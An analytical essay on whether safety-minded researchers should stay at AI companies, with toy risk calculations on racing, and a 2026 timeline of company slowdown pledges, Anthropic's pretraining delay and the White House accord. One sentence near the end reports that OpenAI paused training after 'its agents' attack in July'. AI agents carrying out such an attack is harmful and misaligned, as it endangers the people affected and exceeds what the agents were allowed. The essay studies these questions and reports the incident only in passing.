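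Carlsmith mentions this problem in a note. On some theories of rational choice, people should take account of others whose decisions resemble their own, or follow a policy they would have chosen before knowing their own circumstances. He doesn't work out what such a policy would require, but he thinks at least some safety-minded people would still be right to work at AI companies. The example supports a mixed policy like this. The outcome is best when the five people with the most useful alternatives leave and the rest stay, and no rule that gives everyone the same answer can achieve that. To arrange this, the employees would have to talk to each other before anyone resigned.

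Each safety researcher may correctly decide that she would do slightly more good at Anthropic than anywhere else. But if they all join, governments and independent testers will have nobody left to check Anthropic's claims.

### When staying lends credibility

The calculation changes if worried employees do harm just by being there. They can make a company look careful, which helps it recruit staff and reassure governments. Suppose each of the 20 does 2 units of harm this way. If all 20 stay, they stop the plan, but the total is 30 - 40 = -10. If 15 stay, the total is 30 - 30 + 5 = 5. If all 20 leave, it is 20. Having 15 people stay to press the objection is better than everyone leaving only if each of them does less than 1 unit of harm.

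Hirschman saw something similar among officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in President Johnson's government. Their colleagues came to treat them as the resident doubters, whose objections they could predict and discount. This arrangement let the doubters feel they had done their duty while their colleagues felt they had heard the other side. Hirschman also saw how such people talk themselves into staying. The worse a policy becomes, the more they can believe that somebody sensible is needed inside.

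Hubinger's reply to Coxon could alarm readers or reassure them. He admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one, which should alarm anybody who trusts the company. But he also said it was trying its best, and readers may be reassured that an employee can write so frankly and keep his job. An employee can limit this reassurance by publishing exactly what she does and doesn't endorse, as Carlsmith did. She can also decide beforehand what would make her leave. Carlsmith names a few conditions, but he doesn't set a date or a number of failed objections after which he would go.

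### Whether a careful company should compete

Companies use an argument much like Carlsmith's. They say that if others will build dangerous AI anyway, it is better to have a careful developer among the leaders. 80,000 Hours thinks that such a company could be a huge force for good if it can balance safety against the need to keep up. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models, and this seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones.

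The reply is that a careful company adds another competitor to the race. Anthropic once appeared reluctant to push the most advanced models further, and Carlsmith believes that it took costly steps to avoid doing so before giving in to competitive pressure. In Coxon's view, people at Anthropic understand the danger but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they have to build advanced AI first. If each company believes this about the others, their good intentions will speed up the race.

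The disagreement is about how much risk a careful company adds by increasing competition. Suppose three careless companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and each would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did. If a careful fourth company joins with an equal chance of winning and a 15% risk if it wins, the overall risk falls from 30% to 26.25%. But if the extra competition makes every company rush and adds 5 percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk rises to 31.25%. The careful company helps only if its joining raises each company's risk by less than 3.75 points. Nobody has measured this increase, and the careful company's founders have a strong interest in believing that it is small.

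Entering the AI race and leaving it are also different decisions. Carlsmith says that Anthropic shouldn't shut down on its own at present, because some competitors would continue anyway. He acknowledges that it may have to drop out one day, and wishes he were more confident that it would do so if necessary.

His argument depends on how many rivals would go on regardless. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Amodei proposed in an essay that companies host independent evaluators, coordinate the pace of progress and seek international agreement. Altman agreed, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. If they meant it, the companies are closer to a group that would slow down together than to one that would race whatever happened.

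The companies found it much easier to agree about slowing down than to do it. Huamani and Chan list competition, profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in November by selling shares to the public, and those investors will expect it to grow. Axios reported that, eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

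On 30 November Amodei published a second essay calling for laws on risk assessment and outside audits, and for government power to block training or releases. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next leading model from November to January. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving models to safety and related work, and more than 100 others were following. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the delay. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January.

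A six-week delay weakens the strongest version of the claim that no company can slow down alone, though it doesn't refute the claim. Anthropic could evidently accept some delay without a law or a matching promise from its rivals. OpenAI also paused some training after its agents' attack in July. Delays of months, or a decision to give up the lead, would be a much harder test of the careful company's argument.

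David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies could afford the required checks and small ones couldn't. This is a reasonable worry about any company that asks for rules in its own industry. But a rule can favour Anthropic and still reduce the danger, and some of Amodei's proposals would burden Anthropic too, such as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Coxon thinks Anthropic should go further and refuse to let AI systems build their own successors at all.

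Government officials and the companies that signed the White House accord agreed on deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Neither requirement limits how fast a company may train its next model.
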